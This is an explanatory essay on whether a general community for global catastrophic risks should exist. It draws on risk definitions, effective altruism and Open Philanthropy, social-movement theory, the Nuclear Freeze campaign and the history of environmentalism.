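# Should there be a general community for global catastrophic risks alongside environmentalism, AI safety and other single-issue movements?

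## What would a general global catastrophic risk community be?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, from the death of a large share of humanity to the collapse of civilisation. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who try to prevent one of these catastrophes work only on that one, within a single-issue movement, which is a social movement formed around one problem or a few closely related ones. Environmentalism is a single-issue movement, and so is AI safety, whose members try to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm.

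A smaller number of researchers, donors and activists treat global catastrophic risks as one subject. Some of them want a cross-risk community, made up of people and organisations who identify with reducing catastrophic risks in general. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler et al., 2025) traces concern about these risks to the atomic scientists' warnings about the first nuclear weapons and the protests that followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" only in 2002, and a 2008 essay collection he edited with Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into wider use.

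### Where the threshold lies

Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately left the lower limit for a global catastrophe vague. They counted a disaster with 10 million deaths but not one with 10,000, and saw no need to fix a point in between. Even a specialist can report this threshold in two ways. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, put it at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage, while Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, described it as a range that starts at 10,000 deaths.

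Other definitions set a much higher threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), as quoted by Gizmodo, required the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact. Atkinson's 1999 definition required the deaths of a quarter. In a world of eight billion people, those thresholds are 800 million and two billion deaths, and the second is 200 times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million. The Second World War easily meets the 10 million threshold but neither of the other two.

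None of the numbers marks a natural boundary. The 2022 article *Climate Endgame*, on worst-case climate change, uses both 10% and 25% of world population and concedes that the choice is partly arbitrary. Baum and Barrett make the same criticism of numerical thresholds in general. They find it more meaningful to define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a much worse state. The United States Congress also used no number when it legislated on the subject in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires only that the events "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

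"Existential risk" has a similar problem. Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risks*, covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent world dictatorship could qualify even if nobody died. Congress limited the term to human extinction. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some writers treat existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks, while others use the two terms as synonyms. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the remaining choices, including whether to define the loss in terms of "potential" or expected value. Researchers commonly use the broad sense, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

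The definition partly determines who belongs to the community. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between the first two, but he saw it between the last two, because extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. Someone who accepts this will want a community that concentrates on the few risks that could kill everyone. Baum and Barrett object that Parfit's reasoning takes the recovery of the surviving 1% for granted. If civilisation never recovered, the loss from the smaller war could come close to the loss from extinction, and many more catastrophes would deserve the community's attention. How likely recovery is remains a hard, open empirical question.

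### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the argument over a general community took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good, across many causes. Its members were already comparing malaria nets with campaigns for farm animals, so it was easy for them to start comparing pandemics with nuclear war. Many of them also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism gives them a reason to group the risks together, because each could cut the future short or spoil it, but it isn't the only reason. Baum and Barrett recall that during the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy reportedly told a friend that his decisions would be easy if not for the people not yet born. They disagree, arguing that he faced a terrible decision even if he counted only the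 living. A general community could therefore include people who give the distant future no special weight, though there is disagreement about whether it should try to recruit them.

### Movements, fields and coalitions

The word "community" covers at least three kinds of organisation.

A social movement consists of many people and groups who share an identity and work together for years to change policy or how people live. For example, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain was part of the anti-nuclear movement. Together with the Committee of 100 and Bertrand Russell, it led the large demonstrations that Jehn and colleagues count among the origins of the concern with human extinction.

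A field is a professional network with its own research, jobs, funders and meetings, and it doesn't need mass support. Research on global catastrophic risk is a small example, with no mass movement behind it. Jehn and colleagues searched an open catalogue of scholarly work for every document that mentions global catastrophic or existential risk. They found 3,437 and grouped them by shared references into ten clusters, on subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Output rose from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though some of those mention the terms only in passing.

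In a coalition, organisations keep their own identities and act together on agreed demands. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons brings together hundreds of groups, including medical, religious and humanitarian bodies, to support a treaty that bans the weapons. Member groups have to back the treaty but need not agree on anything else.

### Three proposals under one phrase

People who call for a general community may want any of three things, and evidence that supports one may not support the others.

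Some want a research field across risks. Baum and Barrett give the clearest account of what it would do: establish what the risks are, how big they are, which actions reduce them, and by how much. Their measure of an action's expected cost-effectiveness is

$$ECE(a) = \frac{P_{gc}(*) - P_{gc}(a)}{C(a)}\,X$$

Here $P_{gc}(*)$ is the probability of global catastrophe without action $a$, $P_{gc}(a)$ is the probability with it, $C(a)$ is the cost of the action and $X$ is the severity of a global catastrophe. If $X$ is the same for every catastrophe, it does not affect comparisons between actions. For example, one hypothetical programme might lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 for 100 million dollars, and another by 1 in 20,000 for 20 million. The second reduces the probability two and a half times as much per dollar, even if one programme concerns viruses and the other grain.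 Baum and Barrett admit that catastrophes do differ in severity, so treating $X$ as constant can mislead. The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone can supply the probabilities. Regardless of public opinion, justifying this proposal would require showing that studying the risks side by side changes which actions look best, or reveals remedies that specialists had missed.

A second group wants a shared name for recruiting people. Student groups, funds and careers programmes would use the label "global catastrophic risk", though their recruits may spend their whole careers on a single risk. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a collaboration of students and faculty, offers training, networking and career paths on this model. Several organisations close to effective altruism changed their labels in this direction in about 2023. A contributor to the *Existential risk* page on the EA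 Forum, the movement's main discussion site, collected examples. A grantmaking team with "Longtermism" in its name became a team for "GCR Capacity Building", and a "Longtermism Fund" became the "Emerging Challenges Fund". The contributor guessed that worries about longtermism's public image had driven the changes and that the new labels would attract more donors and workers, but doubted on other grounds that the shift was wise. Testing the second guess would require finding out how many people came in under each label, how long they stayed, what they worked on and whether they would have come anyway.

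The third proposal is for a public movement or coalition against catastrophic risks in general. A movement needs large numbers of people who see catastrophic risk in general as their cause, while a coalition needs only leaders who can agree on a few demands. These could include cross-cutting measures, which lower several catastrophic risks at once. Food reserves are the standard example, because nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and abrupt climate change could each ruin harvests.

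The evidence for this third proposal is social and historical. Some of it concerns framing, which is how a movement describes a problem, its cause, its remedy and the reason to act. Some concerns attention: the finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. If that is true, a general movement might only shift concern from one threat to another. Historians and sociologists have also studied movement spillover, in which people, tactics, ideas or organisations pass from one movement to another, and the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most disruptive groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones.

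A person can consistently accept the first proposal and reject the third. In a 2013 conversation with a grantmaker, Seth Baum gave a reason for doing something close to that. He said that measures to prepare for global catastrophe would probably be easier to pass if governments could justify them by smaller and more common disasters, such as droughts and hurricanes. If he is right, researchers might identify a measure by considering all the risks together, while campaigners might do best to promote it without using the word "catastrophe".

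### Open Philanthropy's question

The grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the conversation contributed to its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early written statement of the whole problem. *Global Catastrophic Risks* considered whether a donor should support work on particular risks or work across risks, and reported no strong view.

Open Philanthropy described its inquiry as brief. It rested mainly on talks with Baum and Carl Shulman, who both worked at organisations concerned with catastrophic risks in general. The staff came away undecided, even though both sources might have been expected to favour the general approach. They listed things a cross-risk donor might fund: preventing major wars, stockpiling food, safeguarding people and knowledge for a recovery, regulating new technology, research, and advocacy. But they did not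 know which of these would work best or how much risk an extra dollar would remove, and they felt somewhat surer about what philanthropy could do against individual risks. That gives a cautious donor some reason to start with single risks, but the difference in confidence reflects what people had studied by 2014 more than what would work.

Open Philanthropy's question was also narrower than whether there should be a general community. A donor can split a budget between options, but a person choosing a career or a movement choosing a name has less room to combine them. Recruitment was not on the 2014 list.

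Later that year, in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), the staff had moved on to choosing among candidate causes. They also did a little work on food security, which Open Philanthropy described as a cross-cutting issue. By 2025 the funder's website listed four programmes under global catastrophic risks. Two dealt with particular dangers (pandemics and advanced AI), and two cut across them (forecasting and "capacity building"). In practice, then, Open Philanthropy answered its own question by choosing both kinds of work. That is sensible for a funder, but it doesn't settle how valuable a general community would be.

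### How to judge an answer

Five tests help determine whether such a community would be worth having. All of them compare it with the existing single-issue movements, because it has to add something to what those movements would have done with the same people and money.

A general community adds people to the field when it recruits those whom no single-issue movement would have reached. Someone who would otherwise have joined a climate group is a transfer, and may be a loss if the climate group would have used them better. Likewise, a general fund increases total funding by attracting new donors, not by renaming an existing budget.

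Expertise is harder to count. Work on engineered viruses and work on missile treaties require different training, and a community of generalists could end up with many people who know only a little about each. But specialists may overlook how one catastrophe can set off another. This test matters most for the research field, while the first two matter most for the recruiting banner.

The main test of a public movement or coalition is its political effect, meaning whether it changes a law, budget or treaty. The American statute of 2022 shows that a single law can address several catastrophic risks. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from more than a dozen parts of government, and to report to Congress every ten years. But an assessment is a modest result, and the statute is not evidence that a general movement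 would achieve more than separate campaigns for, say, arms control and pandemic preparedness.

The last test is whether a community can shift effort as risks change. A general community ought to have its clearest advantage here, since its members have no single cause to defend. Jehn and colleagues found that new documents on pandemics increased in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, while output in every other cluster of the field fell or stayed level. They suggest that researchers who had studied other catastrophes turned to COVID-19. But life scientists did the same that year, with papers on COVID-19 rising fast and papers on everything else declining, so the shift may have little to do with a cross-risk identity.

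## How do movements against a single catastrophic risk form?

A general community would have to add something to the existing single-issue movements, so it helps to know how those movements form. The size of the danger explains surprisingly little. Meyer (1993) observed in *Peace Protest and Policy* that American nuclear weapons policy stayed fairly stable over four decades, while public protest against it rose and fell enormously. Researchers have looked for other explanations in money and organisation, political openings, the way activists describe a problem, and disasters.

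### Four accounts of how movements arise

Until the 1970s, most American research on social movements assumed that people with a grievance came to share a belief about its cause and then organised. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted that grievances and movements were so closely linked. They were willing to assume that every society contains enough discontent to support a movement, provided the movement is well organised and has the backing of an established elite group. One of their examples was the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Older Americans needed money for medical care, but they joined lobbying groups only after the legislation had reached Congress, and a body created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, did the organising.

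McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilisation approach starts from what it takes to run a movement. Its central problem comes from the economist Mancur Olson. A successful movement delivers a collective good, such as cleaner air, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to win it, so each person has a reason to let others do the work. Organisations get round this partly by rewarding participants, for example with a career. They also draw on what McCarthy and Zald called conscience constituents, who give money or time to a cause from which they won't benefit directly, as white Northern liberals did when they supported the civil rights movement in the South. As a society grows richer, such people have more to give, and organisations that rely on them tend to need few volunteers.

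The sociologist Doug McAdam gave politics a larger part in his 1982 book on the Black civil rights movement, which set out the political process model. *Politics of Black Insurgency, 1930-1975* (McAdam and Moore, 1989) later described the model's three elements: how well organised the aggrieved group is, how it rates its chances, and how other political groups are aligned. A war or an economic crisis can upset established politicians' calculations and give bargaining power to a group they used to ignore. The group can exploit this only if it already has organisations to act through, as Black Southerners had in their churches. Its members must also feel angry about an injustice and hopeful that acting together will put it right.

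McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, complained that scholars, himself included, had come to apply this model too mechanically, as if a political opening practically compelled people to protest. He now thought that perceived threats, as well as opportunities, could set off movements in democracies. He also argued that the civil rights movement's roots in churches didn't fully explain it, because ministers and congregations first had to decide that a church was a proper place for political struggle. Political opportunity is also hard to define. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) tested several versions of the idea on civil rights protest and found that the results varied significantly with how broadly they defined the term. A researcher who knows that a movement arose can also usually find some opening that came before it.

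Of the factors that help a movement form, framing is the one activists control most directly. In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford named its three tasks: diagnostic framing identifies the problem and its cause, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. The third is needed because agreement about causes and solutions "does not automatically produce corrective action" (Snow and Benford, quoted in Ciurel 2018). By 2000, scholars were treating framing as equal in importance to resources and political opportunities (Benford and Snow, *Framing Processes and Social Movements*). Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing the research, report that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to win support. By that standard, "The city must repair its shelters" is a better frame than "the government must end homelessness", because it tells people what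 is wrong and who could fix it.

Sometimes an event helps a movement form. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later defined the term precisely enough to measure, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must harm a definable place or community, or reveal the possibility of future harm to one, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at virtually the same time. Officials then have little chance to settle the matter quietly, and groups that already wanted a change can use the event as proof that existing policy has failed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

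Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because many disasters don't produce this effect. School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but seldom lead to new policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after a disaster groups often try to contain an issue as well as expand it, and that the outcome depends partly on who already works in the area. There is also evidence that single disasters rarely create an opportunity for change, and that opportunities arise as experience of the same problem accumulates. COVID-19 fits the definition of a focusing event poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that experts had expected a pandemic, and that it came on slowly and was not confined to one place. It still dominated the agendas of Congress and the American media, but by early 2021 the researchers saw no robust learning from it that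 would help with similar hazards.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

All four accounts are based on harms that people had already suffered. A movement against a future catastrophe lacks some of the conditions these accounts rely on.

One difficulty is that the potential victims are hard to identify in advance. Black Southerners knew that segregation harmed them, but almost anyone could die in a future pandemic, so it is hard for any group to feel singled out and angry. McAdam used this to explain why Americans had not built a sustained grassroots movement on climate change, even though polls showed that they thought it a major problem (Stanford News, *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism*, 2017). He argued that people must feel directly harmed and must believe that joining would make a real difference (The Stanford Daily, *Sociology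 professor sheds light on reasons for lack of grassroots climate change*, 2017). School strikes for the climate began in 2018, so the obstacle was evidently not permanent.

Ordinary people also can't see most of these dangers and have to rely on experts. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer explains antinuclear protest mainly by this dependence. Rival factions of experts usually argue inside government, because each expects a hearing. A faction that is shut out turns to the public, and Meyer suspects it does so more from desperation than from faith in democracy. If he is right, the timing of a movement depends more on splits among experts than on the level of risk. Such a movement must also defend laypeople's right to an opinion. In 1982 the columnist Russell Baker complained that nuclear strategists had become a kind of priesthood, and argued that the public had as much right to question them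 as to question economists.

Finally, success is very hard to observe. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and a campaign halves it. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for twenty years would rise from about 82% to 90%. Twenty years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the campaign had worked, even though it had prevented a great deal of expected harm. Campaigners need smaller successes to show their members, such as a treaty or a cancelled weapon.

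### From fallout to the test ban

Opponents of nuclear weapons had one advantage over campaigners against most other catastrophic risks, because people had already seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists who had built the bomb organised first. They founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and tried to educate the public. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, appealed for public engagement in the journal *Science* in November 1945, and Albert Einstein said the following year that the facts of atomic energy must be carried "to the village square". In resource mobilisation terms, the scientists had expertise and prestige but no large body of supporters. Meyer writes that within a few years fear of the Soviet Union had overtaken fear of nuclear war in the West, and the first wave of concern had ended.

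Nuclear testing revived the movement against nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fallout from other tests drifted far beyond the test sites. Preparations for a future war were already harming people who were not soldiers and had not agreed to the risk. This solved much of the framing problem, because the tests caused the harm, governments carried them out, and the remedy was to stop. "End nuclear testing" was also a smaller demand than the earlier "ban the bomb", and a government could meet it without giving up any weapons.

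The campaigners had organisations that could use the opening. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, worked through conventional politics, while the Committee for Non-violent Action took up civil disobedience. Meyer says that they divided the work on purpose to limit competition, and that their leaders hoped to achieve more this way. The activist Albert Bigelow set out by boat for a nuclear testing area, a protest that a few determined people could carry out without a mass membership.

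In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Meyer counts the treaty as an effect of the international movement, though it fell well short of what the marchers had wanted. The Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers the year before, also added to the pressure for a treaty. The treaty permitted underground tests, and the total number of tests rose after it came into force. It addressed fallout, the part of the problem that people could feel, but did not limit the arms race. Meyer argues that antinuclear movements usually decline this way. Governments show that they can manage the problem, without having to solve it, and mass protest then seems less necessary.

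### The Freeze

The largest of these movements began as an attempt to unite existing groups. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher who had been speaking to peace groups since 1975, decided that they needed common and attainable goals. In mid-1979 she proposed a halt to the nuclear arms race and an end to military intervention abroad, but by December she had dropped the second goal. The main peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they called for the Soviet Union to stop as well.

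Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" of April 1980 proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her small institute published it with three established religious and pacifist bodies: the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. Forsberg and a colleague also wrote a four-year plan in which the campaign would win over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then middle America, before entering electoral politics. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, in the middle of the country, and declined offers of space from peace groups on the East Coast.

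Supporters soon moved faster than planned. In November 1980 they put a freeze resolution on the ballot in western Massachusetts, to the leaders' dismay, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, in what Wittner calls the largest political rally in American history up to then. That autumn nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze approved it, in referenda that covered about a third of the American electorate. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of people supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

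McAdam's later emphasis on threat fits this growth well. In 1979 and 1980 the SALT II arms treaty was failing in Washington. Ronald Reagan then took office with plans for a large nuclear build-up, and his administration said it wanted forces that could "prevail" in a nuclear exchange. Specialists who favoured arms control had lost influence in government. Forsberg's Call came out seven months before Reagan's election, so he did not cause the campaign, but he made it much easier to explain to a neighbour why the issue was urgent.

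A frightening policy, and officials who talked about it carelessly, were enough to set the movement off without a nuclear disaster or any other event of the kind that Birkland describes. The closest thing to a shared shock was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which 100 million people watched in November 1983. But it aired after the great rally and most of the referenda, and survey data in a University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell show that fear of imminent nuclear war had already peaked in 1982.

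The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze into their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election to Reagan, who never negotiated a freeze. Media coverage fell quickly after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the old test-ban organisation, to form a group that took the name Peace Action.

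### What did the protesters achieve?

Wittner argues that the Freeze did much better than it seemed to. He points out that Reagan began to say publicly in April 1982, shortly after senators introduced the freeze resolution, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, often met leaders of the Western peace movement and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed demands from antiwar organisations and from movements of physicians and scientists. By the early 1990s both superpowers had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had reduced their arsenals. Wittner makes a similar case for the whole nuclear age. The Wilson Center's talk announcement, *Confronting the Bomb*, summarises his view that public opinion, driven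 by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons.

Several writers agree with him. University of Notre Dame (2025) credits protest and organised advocacy with most of the progress towards nuclear arms limitation since the 1940s. Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*, a review of a recent history by Henry Richard Maar, accepts Maar's conclusion that the freeze campaign changed the terms of debate and influenced the Reagan administration. The reviewer counts himself among the writers who had already argued this, so his agreement with Maar is not quite independent evidence.

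The Reagan White House took the Freeze campaign seriously, contrary to a former Freeze activist's claim in CounterPunch that Reagan ignored it as if it didn't exist. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner in 1999 that the administration had seen the Freeze as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane had chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and had told them to travel the country and speak against the freeze. Reagan himself claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI did not confirm this. McFarlane's account deserves some weight because politicians usually dislike admitting that protesters worried them. However, it doesn't show that the campaign changed what the White House did.

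The harder objection is that protest may not have caused governments to show restraint. Wittner relies partly on the fact that they showed more of it when protest was at its height. But if Meyer is right that protest grows when experts are divided and policy has become alarming, the same conditions might have led governments to change course anyway. Some writers attribute Reagan's later diplomacy to his long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to want to spend less on the arms race. Meyer notes that while the Freeze was declining, military spending rose and NATO placed new nuclear missiles in Europe. He nevertheless believes that the movement pushed Reagan back towards arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev room for reform at home. He infers such effects by looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protesters.

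The campaign's best-supported effect is Reagan's change of language, because it came quickly and he addressed the protesters directly in making it. The campaign probably also helped to bring arms control back. Crediting the campaign with the treaties that followed is a much larger claim, because it depends on what Gorbachev and Reagan would have done otherwise, which nobody has a good way to find out.

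### What one demand gained and lost

Forsberg's decision to drop nonintervention brought in people who would never have joined a general movement against American foreign policy. Twenty-five national unions, the Roman Catholic Church, the American Nurses Association and the National Education Association endorsed the freeze. Hundreds of national organisations backed it, including many that had never taken a position on defence. They could support the freeze without agreeing with pacifists about anything else. The demand was one sentence long, so it could go on a ballot paper. It also asked for the same restraint from both sides, which gave the campaign an answer when people asked what the Russians would do in the meantime, a question that had hurt its predecessors.

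The freeze campaign never separated itself completely from other causes. Its largest crowd, at the New York rally, gathered under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which combined two demands. But the second demand was an addition to the freeze, and a town meeting in Vermont could vote for the freeze without considering funding for human needs.

Much of the support was hard to use. Many town meetings, city councils and state legislatures endorsed the freeze, but they have no control over nuclear weapons, and Meyer thinks that even members of Congress can usually affect nuclear policy only indirectly. Polls found 72% support for a freeze but gave little indication of how much people would give up for it. A voter could favour a freeze and still choose a president for his handling of the economy, as many must have done in 1984.

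The demand's brevity caused another problem, because people could support the same words for different reasons. In the earlier campaign against antiballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads, some opponents wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence and others hoped to end the arms race altogether. They could march together until a treaty limited the missiles, which satisfied only the first group. The Freeze had the same weakness. Meyer observes that popular campaigns often falter when they have to work out the details of a simple demand, and a mass movement is poorly placed to supervise arms negotiations. Once Reagan was talking about peace and reductions, his administration could claim to share the protesters' aim and disagree only about the method.

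The choice to campaign on a single demand was still defensible. The peace groups had held broader programmes for years without drawing huge crowds in New York. The single demand gave them extraordinary reach for several years, but it also left them dependent on one issue that the government could partly take over.

### Could catastrophic risk in general do the same?

A movement against catastrophic risks in general would need an opponent, a demand and a constituency, and would benefit from an event to rally around. It would have difficulty finding any of these.

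Nuclear freeze campaigners could blame a government for building new missiles, and AI protest groups can picket a particular company's office. A general movement would struggle to find a shared target, because a weapons ministry, an oil company and an AI laboratory have little in common, and nobody is to blame for a volcano. It could fairly accuse governments of neglecting rare disasters in general, but most people find it easier to be angry about something an official did than about a risk assessment he failed to commission.

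A general movement could find a simple demand, since some measures that address several risks are easy to put into words, such as "Build food reserves". But hardly anyone openly opposes food reserves. If movements grow when specialists disagree and one side appeals to the public, a sensible administrative measure with few opponents may attract little passion, and its supporters might do better to lobby for it quietly. A more contentious list, with disarmament, an end to fossil fuels and limits on AI, would arouse strong feelings, but each item would drive away some people who agreed with the others. Forsberg judged in 1979 that even two demands were too many.

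Everyone alive would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not they helped to reduce it, which is Olson's free-rider problem on the largest scale. Future generations would benefit too, but they can't contribute. McCarthy and Zald's theory suggests that support might come from wealthy donors, foundations, and professionals who can make a career of the subject. They could sustain a research field or a recruiting network, but the theory gives much less reason to expect mass participation.

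An actual disaster would probably not change this, because disasters come one kind at a time, and a pandemic draws attention to pandemics. Campaigners for a general movement would have to persuade a frightened public that the pandemic was also a reason to prepare for volcanoes and nuclear weapons, while public health groups offered a simpler message with a clearer remedy. They might succeed if several different disasters happened close together and people began to see them as one failure of preparation. Research on focusing events doesn't rule this out, but where accumulated experience has created opportunities for policy change, it has mostly been experience of the same hazard.

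General organisations played an easily overlooked part in the Freeze. In 1977 McCarthy and Zald compared the American Friends Service Committee and the Fellowship of Reconciliation to business conglomerates, because each pursued a wide variety of goals, and remarked that such general peace and humanitarian groups did not seem to have widespread appeal at the time. Three years later both organisations helped publish Forsberg's Call. They had kept staff, members and contacts together through years when few Americans were thinking about nuclear war, and when they wanted a mass movement they backed a single demand. A general community for catastrophic risks could be useful in the same way, by keeping people and plans ready for whichever danger the public begins to take seriously.

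## How did environmentalism bring many causes under one name?

In 1960, the causes that people now usually group together as environmentalism had little to do with one another. Hikers and birdwatchers ran conservation societies that tried to save wild places. Doctors and city officials dealt with smoke and sewage. Other people worried about insecticides, population growth or fallout from nuclear tests. Within about ten years, many of these people had started to call themselves environmentalists. Opponents of nuclear power later took the same name, followed by climate campaigners. People who want one identity to cover several catastrophic risks can point to at least this one large precedent.

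### How the causes came together

The older American conservation societies cared mainly about places. The Sierra Club, founded in 1892, focused on the mountains of California. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, gave their members a reason to care about chemicals. In *Silent Spring* (1962) she traced the insecticide DDT from sprayed elm trees to the earthworms beneath them, and then to the robins that ate the worms and died. She argued that people were absorbing similar poisons with their food, and she compared pesticides with radioactive fallout, which her readers already feared. Birdwatchers now had much the same complaint as parents worried about radioactive milk, which was that somebody had spread a persistent substance across the country before finding out what it did to living things. The same complaint applied to car exhaust and, much later, carbon dioxide.

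Public alarm grew quickly at the end of the 1960s. In 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and the Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland. The river had burned several times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage, but few people outside Ohio had taken much notice. By 1969 Americans were ready to see a burning river as part of a national problem.

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin proposed a national teach-in on the environment, a method he took from opponents of the Vietnam War. On 22 April 1970 an estimated 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. Nelson gave them no list of demands, and local organisers chose their own subjects, so one town could discuss sewage and another pesticides or population. Earth Day gave people with different demands a shared identity. Randall Forsberg's later Nuclear Freeze campaign, by contrast, asked groups that shared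 no identity to support one demand.

The wave of environmental legislation often credited to Earth Day began before it. On 1 January 1970, President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major projects. Politicians in both parties were already competing over the issue. Congress went on to pass major laws on clean air (1970), clean water (1972) and endangered species (1973). Nixon also set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, largely by moving offices out of other parts of government. Pesticide regulators came from the Department of Agriculture, water pollution staff from the Interior Department, and some of the work on radiation from the Atomic Energy Commission. From then on, campaigners against pesticides and campaigners against smog had to deal with the same agency, whether or not they felt they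 belonged together. Governments abroad soon adopted the category too. The United Nations held a conference on the human environment in Stockholm in 1972 and created its Environment Programme afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the conference as the first international discussion of environmental issues.

### A division of labour

The movement had no central organisation, and its groups specialised. The Environmental Defense Fund began in 1967 with a group of scientists and a lawyer who had gone to court to stop DDT spraying on Long Island. Ecologists supplied evidence that DDT harmed birds, lawyers forced officials to hear it, and in 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT. The National Environmental Policy Act also let lawyers sue agencies that had not properly studied a project's effects. In 1971 opponents of a nuclear power station at Calvert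 Cliffs in Maryland won such a case against the Atomic Energy Commission.

Local groups often had the most direct knowledge of a problem. Lois Gibbs and her neighbours at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, campaigned from 1978 over the chemical dump beneath their district and helped to bring about a federal law on toxic waste sites in 1980. National membership groups lobbied Congress, and most of their members did little beyond paying a subscription, as McCarthy and Zald's theory would predict. Other groups took direct action. Greenpeace, for example, began in 1971 when activists sailed from Vancouver towards an American nuclear test site in Alaska, much as Albert Bigelow had done in the Pacific in the 1950s. Such groups could use confrontational tactics that lobbyists, who needed politicians' goodwill, could not easily use.

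### Climate Action Network

When climate change reached international politics in the late 1980s, environmental groups already knew how to work together. In 1989 about 30 or 40 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, met at a church retreat in Loccum, Germany, and agreed to coordinate their work. They called themselves Climate Action Network (CAN), after the Pesticide Action Network, which one of them had helped create. CAN's *Small Window, Bright Light* (2014), a history made up largely of members' memories, reports nearly 150 member groups by 1995. CAN's *About CAN* now reports more than 2,500 in over 130 countries.

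For years the network had few formal rules. Its members published a newsletter, *ECO*, during the United Nations negotiations, and one recalled that they settled common positions by arguing until four in the morning over what to print. This arrangement broke down at The Hague in 2000. The United States wanted credit for carbon absorbed by forests and farmland. Several of the network's experts spent a night studying the spreadsheet behind the American proposal, found serious faults in it and put their analysis on the front page of *ECO*. According to Pat Finnegan, an Irish campaigner who was there, the European Union had been willing to work with the proposal but then sent it back. Outside, Friends of the Earth Netherlands had built a wall of sandbags around the conference centre. Finnegan concluded that experts in the room need large numbers of people outside it to have their full effect.

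The talks then collapsed, and the campaigners fell out. The big international groups told the Europeans to stand firm, while two American groups said it was crazy not to make a deal. The two sides gave rival press conferences standing on tables at opposite ends of the hall, and journalists shuttled between them. The embarrassment led members to write down how they would reach agreement in future. They met in Bali in early 2001 to plan a formal structure and finished a charter in 2003.

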